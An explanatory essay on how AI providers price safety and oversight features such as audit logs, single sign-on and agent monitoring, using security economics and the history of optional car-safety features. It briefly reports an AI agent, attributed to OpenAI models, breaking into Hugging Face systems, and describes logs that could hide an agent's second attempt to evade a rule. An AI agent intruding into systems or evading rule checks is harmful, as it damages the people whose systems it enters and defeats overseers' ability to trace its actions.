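# Will AI providers charge extra for safety and oversight features?

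## The question and the features it concerns

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a plan table in November 2026 in which the Team plan includes single sign-on but not audit logs, and the Enterprise plan includes both. Single sign-on (SSO) lets staff log in to many services through one account that their employer controls. An audit log is a time-stamped record of who did what in a system, kept for later review. Neither feature is new or unusual, and small firms can leak client data just as large ones can, so it isn't obvious why the Team plan should include one but not the other.

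Every company that sells AI has to decide which protections to include in every plan, which to charge extra for, and on what basis. The question matters more now that customers use agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools and accounts as well as answering questions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents delete files, send messages and issue payments, and after a mistake somebody has to be able to find out what happened.

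"Safety and oversight features" is too broad a category to price as a whole. It includes provider-side safeguards, customer-side controls, identity and access tools, and outside assurance. These differ in who runs them, what they cost and whom they protect.

### Four kinds of feature

A provider-side safeguard is a protection that the AI company runs for all use of its model. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and running a classifier, a program that reads the traffic and flags or blocks what looks dangerous. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews such systems, describes how OpenAI guards its GPT-5 thinking models against biological misuse. A fast filter spots the topic, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. Both cover all of those models' traffic.

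The cost of supplying these safeguards is mostly computing time, which varies widely. Anthropic's first classifiers, aimed largely at requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% for the successor system. Most of the saving comes from a probe of the model's internal activity, which uses very little computation. It screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

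Monitoring agents as they work is more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, for a system that examines a model's reasoning and tool use. In August, a spokesperson said that this was a cost of internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, OpenAI applied a parallel system to all tool-using work by the public version of GPT-6 Astra, at a "significant compute cost" that its *Safety overview* (2026) does not quantify. The August promise does not clearly cover this later system.

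Paying customers get little of the benefit of a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Someone who asks a model for help with a nerve agent does not want the filter, and the people it protects have no contract with the provider.

Customer-side controls are tools that let a customer monitor or limit its own use of AI. They include audit logs, permissions, rules on how long the service keeps data, and the compliance API, which lets the customer's software retrieve records of how staff use the service. Running these controls takes work from both the developer and the customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the developer of an agent responsible for building the logging, and the organisation that deploys the agent responsible for configuring the logging and acting on what it records.

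The price list of WorkOS, which sells ready-made login and logging components to other software firms, gives a rough idea of the supply cost. WorkOS's *Transparent pricing* lists $99 a month per million log events stored. If fifty employees each generate a hundred events a working day and the provider keeps six months of records, it stores about 660,000 events. These fit within one million-event block, so storage costs about $2 per employee per month, including WorkOS's profit. Agents would push the number up, since they act faster than people. The logs benefit the customer first, because it can use them to catch a leak early or satisfy an inspector. They also benefit the people whose records the customer holds, who had no say in which plan it bought.

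SSO and SCIM are both identity and access tools. SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a standard for automatically creating and removing user accounts as people join and leave an organisation. Once the provider connects its service to the customer's staff directory, the customer's administrators decide who has access. Without SCIM, someone has to close each account by hand, and a former employee's account still works if nobody remembers to close it. The employer and anyone whose data the account can access bear most of that risk.

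WorkOS charges $125 a month to connect one customer organisation for SSO, and the same again for directory sync, its product for automatic accounts. The price of each falls to $50 for sellers that connect more than a hundred organisations. Because the fee doesn't depend on the number of users, SSO at the top rate costs the seller $6.25 a head each month for a customer with twenty staff and 25 cents a head for one with five hundred. This gives sellers a real but modest reason to be less generous to small customers. Anthropic is apparently a WorkOS customer too, since its records of SCIM changes carry a WorkOS event number, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. The price it pays is not public, but a company of its size presumably does not pay list price.

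Outside assurance means an audit or certificate from someone other than the seller. An audit log is evidence that an auditor might use, not an audit itself. The cost is the auditor's fee and the time staff spend answering the auditor's questions, and it hardly depends on how many customers the provider has. Both buyers and the public benefit. Few buyers can inspect a model themselves, so without an outside check they have to take the provider's word.

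This part of the market is young. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The usual worry is that the company under review pays its reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a scale of assurance levels for AI companies, discusses the risks of this "auditee pays" model and the alternatives in an appendix.

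### How an audit log works

An audit log is a chronological record of system activities, including who gained access and what operations they performed, according to the *audit log* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. The software adds an entry each time something notable happens and does not remove old ones. In the logs of the French company Mistral, each entry holds the time, the actor (a person, a software key or the system itself), the event, the thing affected and some context, according to Mistral AI's *Audit logs*.

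Now suppose that a company's billing agent has emailed a client something that it should not have. A good entry for that email, here an invented one, might look like this:

```
time        2026-11-17 14:32:08 UTC
actor       agent "billing-helper", for j.ortiz@example.com
action      send email
target      client@example.net
data used   customer record 4471, opened 14:31:40
rule check  first draft blocked 14:31:52, second draft passed
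approval    j.ortiz@example.com, 14:32:01
previous    fingerprint of the entry before this one: 9f3c...
```

An ordinary business log would hold the first four lines. From those alone, an investigator could tell that the agent sent the email and for whom, but not where the data came from or whether anyone agreed to it. The next three lines supply that information, and Nian and colleagues argue that most agent systems record such steps badly or not at all. If the log omits the blocked first draft, for example, nobody can tell whether the email was clean or was a second attempt that evaded the rule.

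They also point out that checking a rule against a log has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log lacks the information to tell. A single missing field can force the third result every time. If the log has no field for approvals, it cannot show whether a human approved the email, no matter how many entries it has.

The last line guards against tampering. The fingerprint (a "hash") is a short code that software computes from the text of the previous entry. If an intruder or the agent rewrites that entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which reveals the change. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it runs and recording it in tamper-evident form added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave this out.

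Commercial logs contain less detail than the invented entry. The audit-log export that Anthropic offers to Enterprise customers covers the past 180 days and identifies chats and projects by number, without their titles or contents. The activity feed in its compliance API keeps records for six years, and customers can search them within a minute of the event. However, some processes that Anthropic runs on a user's behalf appear under that user's name, so customers need to interpret the actor field carefully.

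During an incident, software can compare new log entries with the usual pattern and raise an alarm, for example when an agent that usually opens thirty customer records a day opens four thousand. Afterwards, investigators sort the entries by time and actor to reconstruct the sequence of events.

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, needed both in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses language models to sift the company's security records combined several signals to flag the intrusion. The team then ran AI analysis over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Within hours, rather than the usual days, it had the timeline and a list of the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched. The log did not show whose agent it was. OpenAI announced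 five days after the disclosure that its own models were responsible, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face was reading records from its own machines. A company whose agent runs inside a provider's service has to rely on the records the provider chooses to share to know what happens there, so it matters which plan includes them.

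But more logging is not always better. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may hold the whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and any personal data it fetched, which makes the log worth stealing. Customers may therefore have good reason to want a say in what the service records.

### Four ways to sell a feature

The most generous arrangement is to include a feature and turn it on by default. OpenAI does this with its monitoring of Astra, which covers all tool-using work on the public model. A provider can still recover the expense of an included feature through its general price, where customers don't see it.

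A provider can also include a feature but leave it off by default. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does this with logging on Bedrock, its service for running AI models from several companies. Bedrock can record the full text of every request and response, but according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, recording is off by default and the customer must first set up a place to store the records. A price list doesn't show whether an included feature is on, but a customer who never turned on recording will have no record to search after an incident.

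Some features come only with a more expensive plan. Mistral offers audit logs only on its Enterprise plan, where they are on from the start. Among Claude's workplace plans, only Enterprise includes Anthropic's compliance API, and it stays off until the customer's Primary Owner, the account's top administrator, enables it, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Activity before then is not recorded.

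Finally, a provider can charge separately for the feature, either as an add-on to a plan or by use. For example, Anthropic charges developers 1.1 times the normal rate for requests that must be processed only in the United States.

A "premium" safety feature may be one that comes only with a more expensive plan or one that is sold separately. The difference is large for a small customer, which could buy logs alone if they were priced per million events but would have to pay for everything else in the Enterprise plan if they came only with it.

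The answer may well differ by kind of feature. Provider-side safeguards are awkward to sell as a premium, because if a provider screened only Enterprise traffic for weapons requests, anyone with bad intentions would use a cheaper plan. An audit's findings are relevant to everyone who uses the model, although a provider could still charge for access to the report. Customer-side controls and identity tools are the easiest to give to some customers and not others, and Anthropic's table shows Team and Enterprise differing in these features. The division between the two plans also changes over time. In August 2025 Anthropic listed SSO as exclusive to Enterprise, but fifteen months later Team customers had it too.

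## Why sellers withhold security: the economics, 1970 to 2006

A software company can often add a protection to its cheapest plan for very little, but earn more by leaving it out. Economists worked out most of the reasons between 1970 and 2006, first by studying used cars and laser printers, and later computer security. One reason is that buyers cannot recognise good security and so will not pay for it. Another is that the seller wants its cheap plan to look unattractive to rich customers. A third is that the losses from a breach often fall on people who took no part in the sale.

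### Quality that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a hypothetical used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are but buyers don't. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should be sold, because some buyer values it more than its owner does.

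At a price of $2,000, every owner would sell. The average car is then worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so a buyer who can't tell good cars from bad will pay no more than $1,500. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them. The average car still on offer is now worth $1,125 to a buyer. At $1,125 more owners drop out, and buyers will then pay only about $844. The price falls by a quarter each round until no cars are left for sale. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and three quarters of p to a buyer, so there is no price that buyers will accept.

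The market collapses this completely only because of the numbers in the example. If every car were worth at least twice as much to a buyer as to its owner, all of them would sell. But the tendency is general, and "market for lemons" (a lemon is a bad car) now means any market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad, so good ones sell for too little and may disappear.

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), argue that software is a market in which buyers can't judge quality. A vendor can claim that its product is secure, but buyers have no reason to believe it, and often the vendor doesn't know whether the claim is true. A company that spends an extra year testing its code therefore can't charge more for it, and during that year a rival could sell a product with more features.

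Akerlof also described remedies. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad product to the seller, who knows more about it. A brand lets customers retaliate by no longer buying anything that carries the name. Licences and diplomas certify skills that are hard to judge.

Software vendors mostly avoided the first of these, and certificates have a poor record. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares two schemes for evaluating secure products. Under the American Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it planned to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory. That is weak evidence about the scheme as a whole, since disputed evaluations are likely to be worse than most.

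Anderson and Moore describe better evidence from Benjamin Edelman's research on websites. About 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those that one large vendor had certified as trustworthy. Dubious companies had more to gain from a certificate, so they were keener to buy one.

The lemons argument applies to qualities that a customer can't inspect, such as how well a model resists misuse, or whether a log that looks complete omits the actions that a rule blocked. It doesn't explain why a cheap plan has no audit log, because anyone can see from the plan table that the log is missing. The economics of pricing better explains why sellers withhold protections that buyers can see and compare.

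### Cheap versions made worse on purpose

In 1849 the French economist Jules Dupuit asked why railway companies ran third-class carriages without roofs when a roof would have cost a few thousand francs. In a passage that Anderson quotes at length, Dupuit argued that the companies did this "to frighten the rich" rather than to save money. They wanted to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third.

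Economists call this versioning, which means selling better and worse versions of a product so that buyers who value it more pay more. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) worked out the mathematics for a seller without competitors. The seller knows how much customers' tastes vary but not which customer has which taste, so it has to offer everyone the same menu of versions and prices and let them choose. A buyer who values each unit of quality at θ dollars gains θq − p from a version of quality q at price p.

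Suppose a seller has two kinds of buyer, keen and less keen. The seller might begin by offering the less keen buyers a version good enough that one more improvement would cost exactly what it is worth to them, and charging all they will pay. Keen buyers value that version at more than its price, so the seller has to give them at least as good a bargain on the better version to keep them from choosing the cheaper one.

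Suppose the seller makes the cheap version slightly worse and lowers its price to match. It loses almost nothing on the less keen buyers, because the last bit of quality was worth barely more to them than it cost to provide. But keen buyers now find the cheap version less attractive, so the seller can charge all of them more for the better one. If the cut in quality is small enough, the gain always exceeds the loss, so a profit-seeking monopolist always makes some cut.

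The size of the cut depends on how many buyers there are of each kind. If quality q costs q²/2 to produce, less keen buyers value a unit at $10 and keen buyers at $20, then Mussa and Rosen's condition for the best cheap version becomes:

```
quality of cheap version = 10 − (number of keen buyers / number of less keen buyers) × (20 − 10)
```

In a competitive market, the less keen buyers would get a quality of 10. With eighty of them and twenty keen buyers, the monopolist gives them 7.5. With fifty of each, the formula gives zero, so the seller stops serving them. The keen buyers get a quality of 20 in all three cases, but they still lose more from the monopoly than the less keen buyers because they pay much more than they would under competition for the same quality.

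In that model better quality costs more to make, so a cheap version saves the seller some money. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, studied manufacturers that make a good product and then deliberately damage some of the units. The best-known case is IBM's cheaper laser printer of 1990, which ran at half the speed of the more expensive model. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), *PC Magazine* discovered that it was the same printer with a few extra chips to slow it down. Hahn (2002), in *Damaged Durable Goods*, notes that the slow printer cost more to make than the fast one, so IBM can't have sold it to save on production.

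Damaging a product isn't always profitable. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives a test for two versions that cost the same to supply. The test compares how much each buyer values the full and stripped versions, after subtracting the production cost from both. Selling both versions is profitable if the stripped version's share of the full product's net value is smaller for buyers who value the full product more. If that share is the same for every buyer, the seller does better with one version.

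For a seller, the ideal stripped-down version is as useful as possible to customers who would never pay much and as useless as possible to those who would. McAfee thought Microsoft had come close with Windows XP Home, which lacked remote control of the machine and various tools for managing computers across a company, features that home users hardly missed. Office 2003 fitted the theory badly, because even the standard edition included the spreadsheet and presentation programs that businesses wanted.

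Audit logs look well suited to the purpose. A bank needs them to satisfy inspectors and investigate its own staff, while a five-person design studio may never open them. Single sign-on similarly appeals to customers with hundreds of accounts to manage, and software companies later used it for much the same purpose.

### Eighty small firms and twenty large ones

An invented example shows how the incentives work for logs. One company sells a service to a hundred customers, who value it per month as follows:

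| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 80 | 20 |
| Value of the service without logs | $20 | $30 |
| Extra value of logs | $4 | $40 |
| Value of the service with logs | $24 | $70 |

Logs cost the seller $1 per customer, and the rest of the service costs nothing to supply to an extra customer. Every firm values its logs at more than $1, so every firm should have them.

If the seller includes logs for everyone, it can charge at most $24 without losing the small firms. It earns 100 × ($24 − $1) = $2,300. Charging $70 and serving only the large firms would earn $1,380, so with a single version the seller would serve everyone.

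It can also sell a basic version without logs at $20, which the small firms will buy, and a logged version at a higher price. The large firms value the logged version at $70, but the seller can't charge them that. A large firm could buy the basic version instead, paying $20 for something it values at $30, and come out $10 ahead. The logged version has to leave it at least as well off, so $70 minus the price must be at least $10, and the price can't exceed $60. At $61 the firm would gain only $9 and would switch to the basic version. At exactly $60 it has no reason to prefer either, and the example assumes that it takes the logs. (A cautious seller would charge $59.)

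At these two prices, the seller earns 80 × $20 from the small firms and 20 × ($60 − $1) from the large ones, for a total of $2,780.

| Monthly result | Logs for everyone at $24 | Basic at $20, logged at $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | $2,300 | $2,780 |
| Small firms' gain over the price | $0 | $0 |
| Large firms' gain over the price | $920 | $200 |
| Total | $3,220 | $2,980 |

The total falls by $240 because the seller no longer supplies eighty sets of logs, each worth $4 to its users and costing $1 to provide. The seller accepts this loss because leaving the logs out of the cheap version lets it charge each large firm $36 more, or $720 altogether, which puts it $480 ahead. The large firms keep their logs, but their extra $720 covers both the $240 loss and the seller's gain.

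McAfee's test supports the same conclusion, although the two versions differ in cost by a dollar. The basic version gives a small firm 83% of the full value but a large firm only 43%.

The cost of supplying the logs hardly matters here. Even if it were zero, the seller would earn $2,800 by selling two versions and only $2,400 by including logs for everyone. Cheaper storage alone therefore won't lead the seller to add logs to the basic plan, and a high price doesn't show that a feature is expensive to supply.

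Two other changes would reverse the seller's choice. First, customers without logs might cost it money, perhaps because its support staff spend hours helping them work out what went wrong, or because a badly handled leak damages its reputation. The $480 advantage works out to $6 for each of the eighty small firms, so if a customer without logs costs the seller more than $6 a month, it does better to give everyone logs. Second, large firms might value logs less. Every dollar off that value takes a dollar off the price of the logged version, and the advantage disappears once the value falls to $16. Below that, the extra revenue from the twenty large firms no longer makes up for the $3 of profit lost on each of the eighty small ones.

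In this example, a seller with another feature to charge for, such as faster support, would withhold both that feature and the logs from the cheaper plan. The extra $36 from each large firm does not depend on what else the expensive plan contains, as long as firms value the features independently.

If the seller could tell large firms from small ones, it would have no reason to withhold anything. It could charge small firms $24 and large firms $70 for the same logged service and earn $3,220. Mussa and Rosen make the same point in general terms: a monopolist that can set a separate price for each buyer supplies the same quality as a competitive market would, but at a much higher price. Charging per employee or by use is only a rough way of doing this, because a bank may value its logs far more than a restaurant chain with the same number of staff.

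### Losses that fall on other people

This section has so far covered only gains and losses to the seller and its customers. Security failures often hurt others, and around 2000 a few computer scientists and economists began to study the consequences of this. Anderson's 2001 paper is sometimes said to have founded the subject, but his later memoir, *Security Economics*, gives a longer history that includes his work with the economist Hal Varian and a first workshop in June 2002.

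The example of cash machine fraud drew many of them in. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. According to Anderson, American banks nevertheless spent less on security than the European banks and suffered much less fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute the British result to moral hazard, which is carelessness by people who don't bear the cost of it. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they stopped looking for faults, and fraud became an epidemic.

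This is a comparison of a few countries, not an experiment, and their banks surely differed in other ways. The result is still striking because American banks did not spend more, which rules out the obvious alternative explanation. Anderson generalizes that we should expect trouble wherever the party that could protect a system does not suffer when it fails. He says the real motives behind the design of security systems include shifting risk onto others and charging different prices for much the same service.

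Varian noticed a related problem with antivirus software. Anderson reports that a computer owner might happily pay $100 to protect the machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop intruders from using it to attack Amazon. The harm to Amazon is an externality, a cost that falls on someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller. Varian proposed that network operators should pay for attacks that come from their networks. They could then press their users to install protection, or include it in the subscription. Making operators pay for the damage could therefore turn an optional extra into an included feature, which is the outcome at issue with AI plans.

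Even a firm that bears all its own losses should not buy every protection on offer. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much such a firm should spend when each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. For two broad families of cases, they found that the best amount is never more than about 37% of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

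The 37% figure comes from a short calculation. Suppose a firm expects to lose A dollars a year, and spending z dollars on protection reduces this to A × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the spending works. Every dollar then removes the same fraction of the remaining expected loss. If protection is worth buying at all, the firm minimizes the total of spending and remaining loss at z = ln(kA)/k. As a share of A, this is ln(x)/x with x = kA, which is largest when x equals e, about 2.718, where it equals 1/e, or roughly 37%.

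The right amount is often much lower than this ceiling. The ceiling applies only if protection reduces risk gradually. If a single purchase removed the entire risk, a firm should be willing to pay almost the whole expected loss for it.

More important for this subject, the formula counts only the firm's own losses. A firm with a one-in-ten chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million expects to lose $100,000, and should spend at most about $37,000 on protection. If the breach would also cost its clients $4 million that they could never recover from the firm, its ceiling stays the same, although counting their losses would raise it to about $184,000. A firm buying security can therefore follow Gordon and Loeb's advice exactly and still buy far too little once other people's losses are counted.

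Protection can also be a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian starts from the familiar problem that people contribute too little to such goods because they hope others will do the work. The severity of the problem depends on how their efforts combine, which Anderson and Moore illustrate with a medieval city. The city's fate depends on everyone's total effort in a long war of attrition, on the laziest family in a siege where each family guards a stretch of the wall, and on the best knight if two champions meet in single combat.

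When a system's reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does the work and the rest free-ride. When it depends on the weakest part, the person with the least to gain sets the level of effort, and nobody benefits from doing more. In Varian's model, adding people makes a system more reliable if their efforts combine and less reliable if the weakest part determines the outcome.

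As with the city wall, one business's security can depend on another's software plan. Suppose a bank buys an expensive plan with full logs, but its small accountancy firm keeps the bank's files in a cheap plan with none. An intruder who takes the files from the accountant may go unnoticed. The bank might gladly pay a few dollars a month for the accountant's logs, but the vendor sells plans one customer at a time, so the bank has no easy way to do this.

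Logs can also resemble the champion. If one well-equipped customer spots a flaw in a shared service and the provider repairs it, every customer is safer, including those that didn't pay for logs. Small customers' lack of logs then matters less, provided that someone has logs and checks them. The theory doesn't establish which comparison is better, and the answer probably differs between a fault in the provider's own system and a stolen password at one customer.

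Suppose that in the invented price list, logs at a small firm would also save its clients an average of $10 a month, because they would learn sooner that their records had leaked. Selling eighty small firms the basic version, without logs, then loses another $800 a month in savings, for a total loss of $1,040. But the seller still earns $2,780 by leaving logs out of the basic version and $2,300 by including them for everyone, and a small firm still values logs at $4. Neither has any reason to count the clients' $800, so the price list stays the same.

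If the law made the seller pay the $10 of harm for each customer without logs, selling two versions would earn only $1,980, and the seller would include logs for everyone. If it had to pay only half the harm, it would still sell two versions, because $5 is below the $6 at which its choice changes. A mild rule can therefore lower the seller's profit without giving any more customers logs.

Suppose instead that all customers, including large firms, had to pay for the harm. A small firm would value the unlogged service at only $10, so the seller would have to cut its price to $10. Large firms would still gain $10 by choosing the unlogged version, so the price of the logged version would stay at $60. The seller's profit from offering two versions would again be $1,980, and it would still earn more by giving everyone logs.

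That result holds only if customers know about the harm and expect to pay for it. A small firm that would go bankrupt before paying, or that doubts anyone would trace the leak to it, will value logs at far less than the full amount. Anderson and Moore cite the legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. The seller is surely best placed to supply logs, since it can turn them on for everybody with one decision. But the customer is usually the one who can best read the logs and act on them, and it might grow as careless as the British banks if it carried no liability at all.

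### What the theory leaves open

Whether versioning hurts customers depends on what the seller would have done with only one version to sell. Suppose the values in the example stay the same, but there are sixty small firms and forty large ones. With one version, the seller would now charge $70, serve only the large firms and earn $2,760, which is more than the $2,300 it would earn from serving everyone. With two versions, it earns $3,560. The small firms get a service they would otherwise have gone without, and the large firms pay $60 instead of $70.

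No buyer or seller is worse off, and some are better off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Deneckere and McAfee found that damaging goods can have this effect. Hahn derives the same result in a model with two kinds of buyer, but notes in a footnote that welfare falls if the seller would have served everyone anyway. With the values used here, the effect on welfare changes when at least 34 of the hundred customers are large.

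A rule that required logs in every plan would therefore help small firms in the first market and might drive them out of the second. Sixty more firms handling client data without logs could also harm outsiders, which neither model counts. Hahn is less optimistic about products that last, because some buyers of a damaged version would otherwise have waited for the good one to get cheaper, and they may end up with less. A monthly subscription is closer to renting, where this problem doesn't arise as long as the seller can commit to its future prices.

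The effects of competition are just as hard to generalise about. In the worked example, a rival could offer every firm logs at $24 and take all twenty large firms from the $60 plan. If the two sellers kept undercutting each other, the price of the logged version would fall towards its cost of $1, and every firm would buy it. McAfee notes that when both versions cost the same to supply, a competitive market would offer only the better one.

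Software markets rarely work so smoothly. Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so a price equal to the cost of one more copy would never repay the developers. Customers also find it expensive to switch, so a company that overcharges them is less likely to lose them. And when each user attracts others, companies race to be first to market. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as shipping the product on Tuesday and getting it right by version three, and considers it perfectly rational. Anderson and Moore add that companies building a platform tend to neglect security while they are winning customers, then add too much of it later to lock those customers in.

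Even in Mussa and Rosen's model, the comparison between monopoly and competition depends heavily on what is assumed about buyers' tastes. De Meza (1997), in *Product diversity under monopoly*, changed that assumption only mildly and found that a monopolist may sell some versions of higher quality than a competitive industry would. Economists have since begun to model safety spending by AI companies directly. The effect of competition is likely to vary by protection. Rivals can advertise a log in a plan table, and may give it away to win business. They gain much less from careful testing that customers cannot check, and may skip it in the rush to release.

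## Safety sold as an option in cars and aircraft, 2007 to 2024

Carmakers charged extra for safety long before AI subscriptions existed, and the results are easier to measure. American authorities record every fatal crash, so researchers can compare cars that have a safety feature with the same models without it. Stability control and automatic braking were both optional extras before they became standard, the first under a federal rule and the second mostly through a voluntary pledge. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one cockpit alert worked only if the plane's owner had bought a separate option, and Boeing acknowledged this only after the first of two fatal crashes.

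### Stability control: a federal rule

Electronic stability control (ESC) detects that a driver is about to lose control, then brakes individual wheels and reduces the throttle to keep the car on course. European carmakers developed it in the early 1990s. By 2006 it was standard on 40% of American models and optional on another 15%, according to the Sun Journal (2006). The option could cost as little as $200, but some carmakers sold it only in a bundle with other equipment for up to $2,000.

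There was already good evidence that electronic stability control (ESC) worked. A 2004 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, found that ESC cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 56%. Two years later the institute was calling for ESC on every vehicle, as CNN Money's *Study* (2006) reported. A longer study, of fatal crashes from 1999 to 2008, used each model's crash rate before it had ESC to estimate how many crashes the version with ESC would have had if ESC made no difference, then compared that estimate with the actual number. The risk of a fatal crash was 33% lower overall and 49% lower for single-vehicle crashes, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation. The 2004 estimate was a little high, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

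Buyers were slower to act on this than the insurers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) estimates that 10% of new vehicles had ESC in the 2003 model year and 29% in 2006. Carmakers planned to reach 71% by 2011, and the agency wanted 100%.

The agency expected the rule to cost $985 million a year. With annual sales of 17 million, that is about $200 for each car that would otherwise have lacked ESC. Once every vehicle on the road had ESC, the rule would save between 1,547 and 2,534 lives a year, or roughly one life for every 1,900 to 3,200 cars that gained ESC because of it. Even at the low estimate, the cost is about $640,000 per life saved, before counting any injuries avoided, compared with the $3.75 million at which the agency valued preventing a death.

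At $200, then, ESC was a bargain. But some bundles cost $2,000, and at that price the same calculation gives between $3.9 million and $6.4 million per life saved, so a buyer who wanted nothing else in the bundle had much less reason to take it. This looks like versioning, with a safety feature helping to draw buyers towards more expensive cars. It also suggests that low take-up is poor evidence that buyers don't value a protection, because they may have turned it down to avoid paying for extras such as leather seats.

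NHTSA instead attributed the market failure to an externality, because some of the benefit goes to people outside the car. That argument seems weak here. In the agency's low estimate, all the lives saved come from single-vehicle crashes, and in the high estimate all but 437 do. Most of the people at risk were in the car that lacked the equipment, although passengers usually had no say in buying it.

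In 2005, Congress ordered a rule on electronic stability control (ESC) with a deadline of April 2009, and NHTSA issued it two years early. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) required ESC on all new light vehicles by September 2011, with exceptions for small manufacturers and for companies that finish or alter vehicles. Larger carmakers had to fit it to 55% of the vehicles they built from September 2008, then 75%, then 95%. NHTSA had first proposed 30%, 60% and 90%, and presumably felt able to go faster because carmakers already planned to fit ESC widely.

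It is hard to say how much of the spread of electronic stability control (ESC) was voluntary. Carmakers planned to fit it to nearly three quarters of new cars by 2011, but they made those plans after Congress had ordered a rule, and NHTSA concedes that the order may have influenced them.

The rule also required little that the better carmakers weren't already doing. Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, complained that it required less advanced systems than those already on the road. In *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* (Claybrook, 2007), she warned that this made carmakers less likely to keep selling the superior ones. In response to similar criticism, NHTSA said it had too little data to measure what the extra features added. A rule modelled on existing products makes lagging carmakers catch up, and most of the easy gains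 were in their cars.

Even a complete mandate for electronic stability control (ESC) took a long time to reach all drivers, because it applied only to new cars. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* reports that 47% of registered vehicles in 2014 had come with ESC as standard or optional equipment, and that the insurers' data institute did not expect the figure to reach 95% until 2032. An AI provider could turn on audit logs for every customer in the same week it decided to do so.

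### Automatic braking: a pledge with a low bar

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does too little. Consumer Reports' *Automatic Braking for All* describes how some carmakers sold it in premium packages with heated seats and chrome trim. The externality is more obvious here, because AEB also protects people who didn't buy the car, such as those in the car ahead and, if the system can detect them, pedestrians.

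In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make AEB standard on "virtually all" their lighter vehicles, which in practice meant 95%, by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later. NHTSA and IIHS had challenged them to do it, and IIHS (2016) published NHTSA's estimate that the pledge would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could.

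The companies moved at different speeds. By August 2020 ten of the twenty had reached 95%, but five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis, whose brands include Ram, went from 43% in 2021 to 96% in 2022. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche were all between 70% and 75% in 2022. A year later all four were at 96% or more, which meant all twenty companies had reached 95%, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

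IIHS helped to broker the pledge, so it has an interest in praising the result. Still, the late rush suggests that the deadline mattered, since four quite different companies are unlikely to have seen a sudden rise in demand for automatic brakes in the same twelve months, though AEB would surely have spread to some extent anyway, as ESC did. The pledge was also hard to drop quietly because it set a number and a date, and the makers publicly reported their percentages every year.

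Blind spot warning, which alerts a driver to a vehicle alongside, gives a rough idea of what happens without a pledge. Consumer Reports' *A High Price on Safety* covered the fifteen best-selling models of 2020. The warning was standard on the cheapest version of only three. On eleven others, buyers had to spend a median of $2,510 more to get it, and on the Ford F-150 pickup they had to spend $12,285 more. Those sums pay for a higher version of the vehicle and everything else it includes, so they greatly overstate what the warning itself is worth or costs to make.

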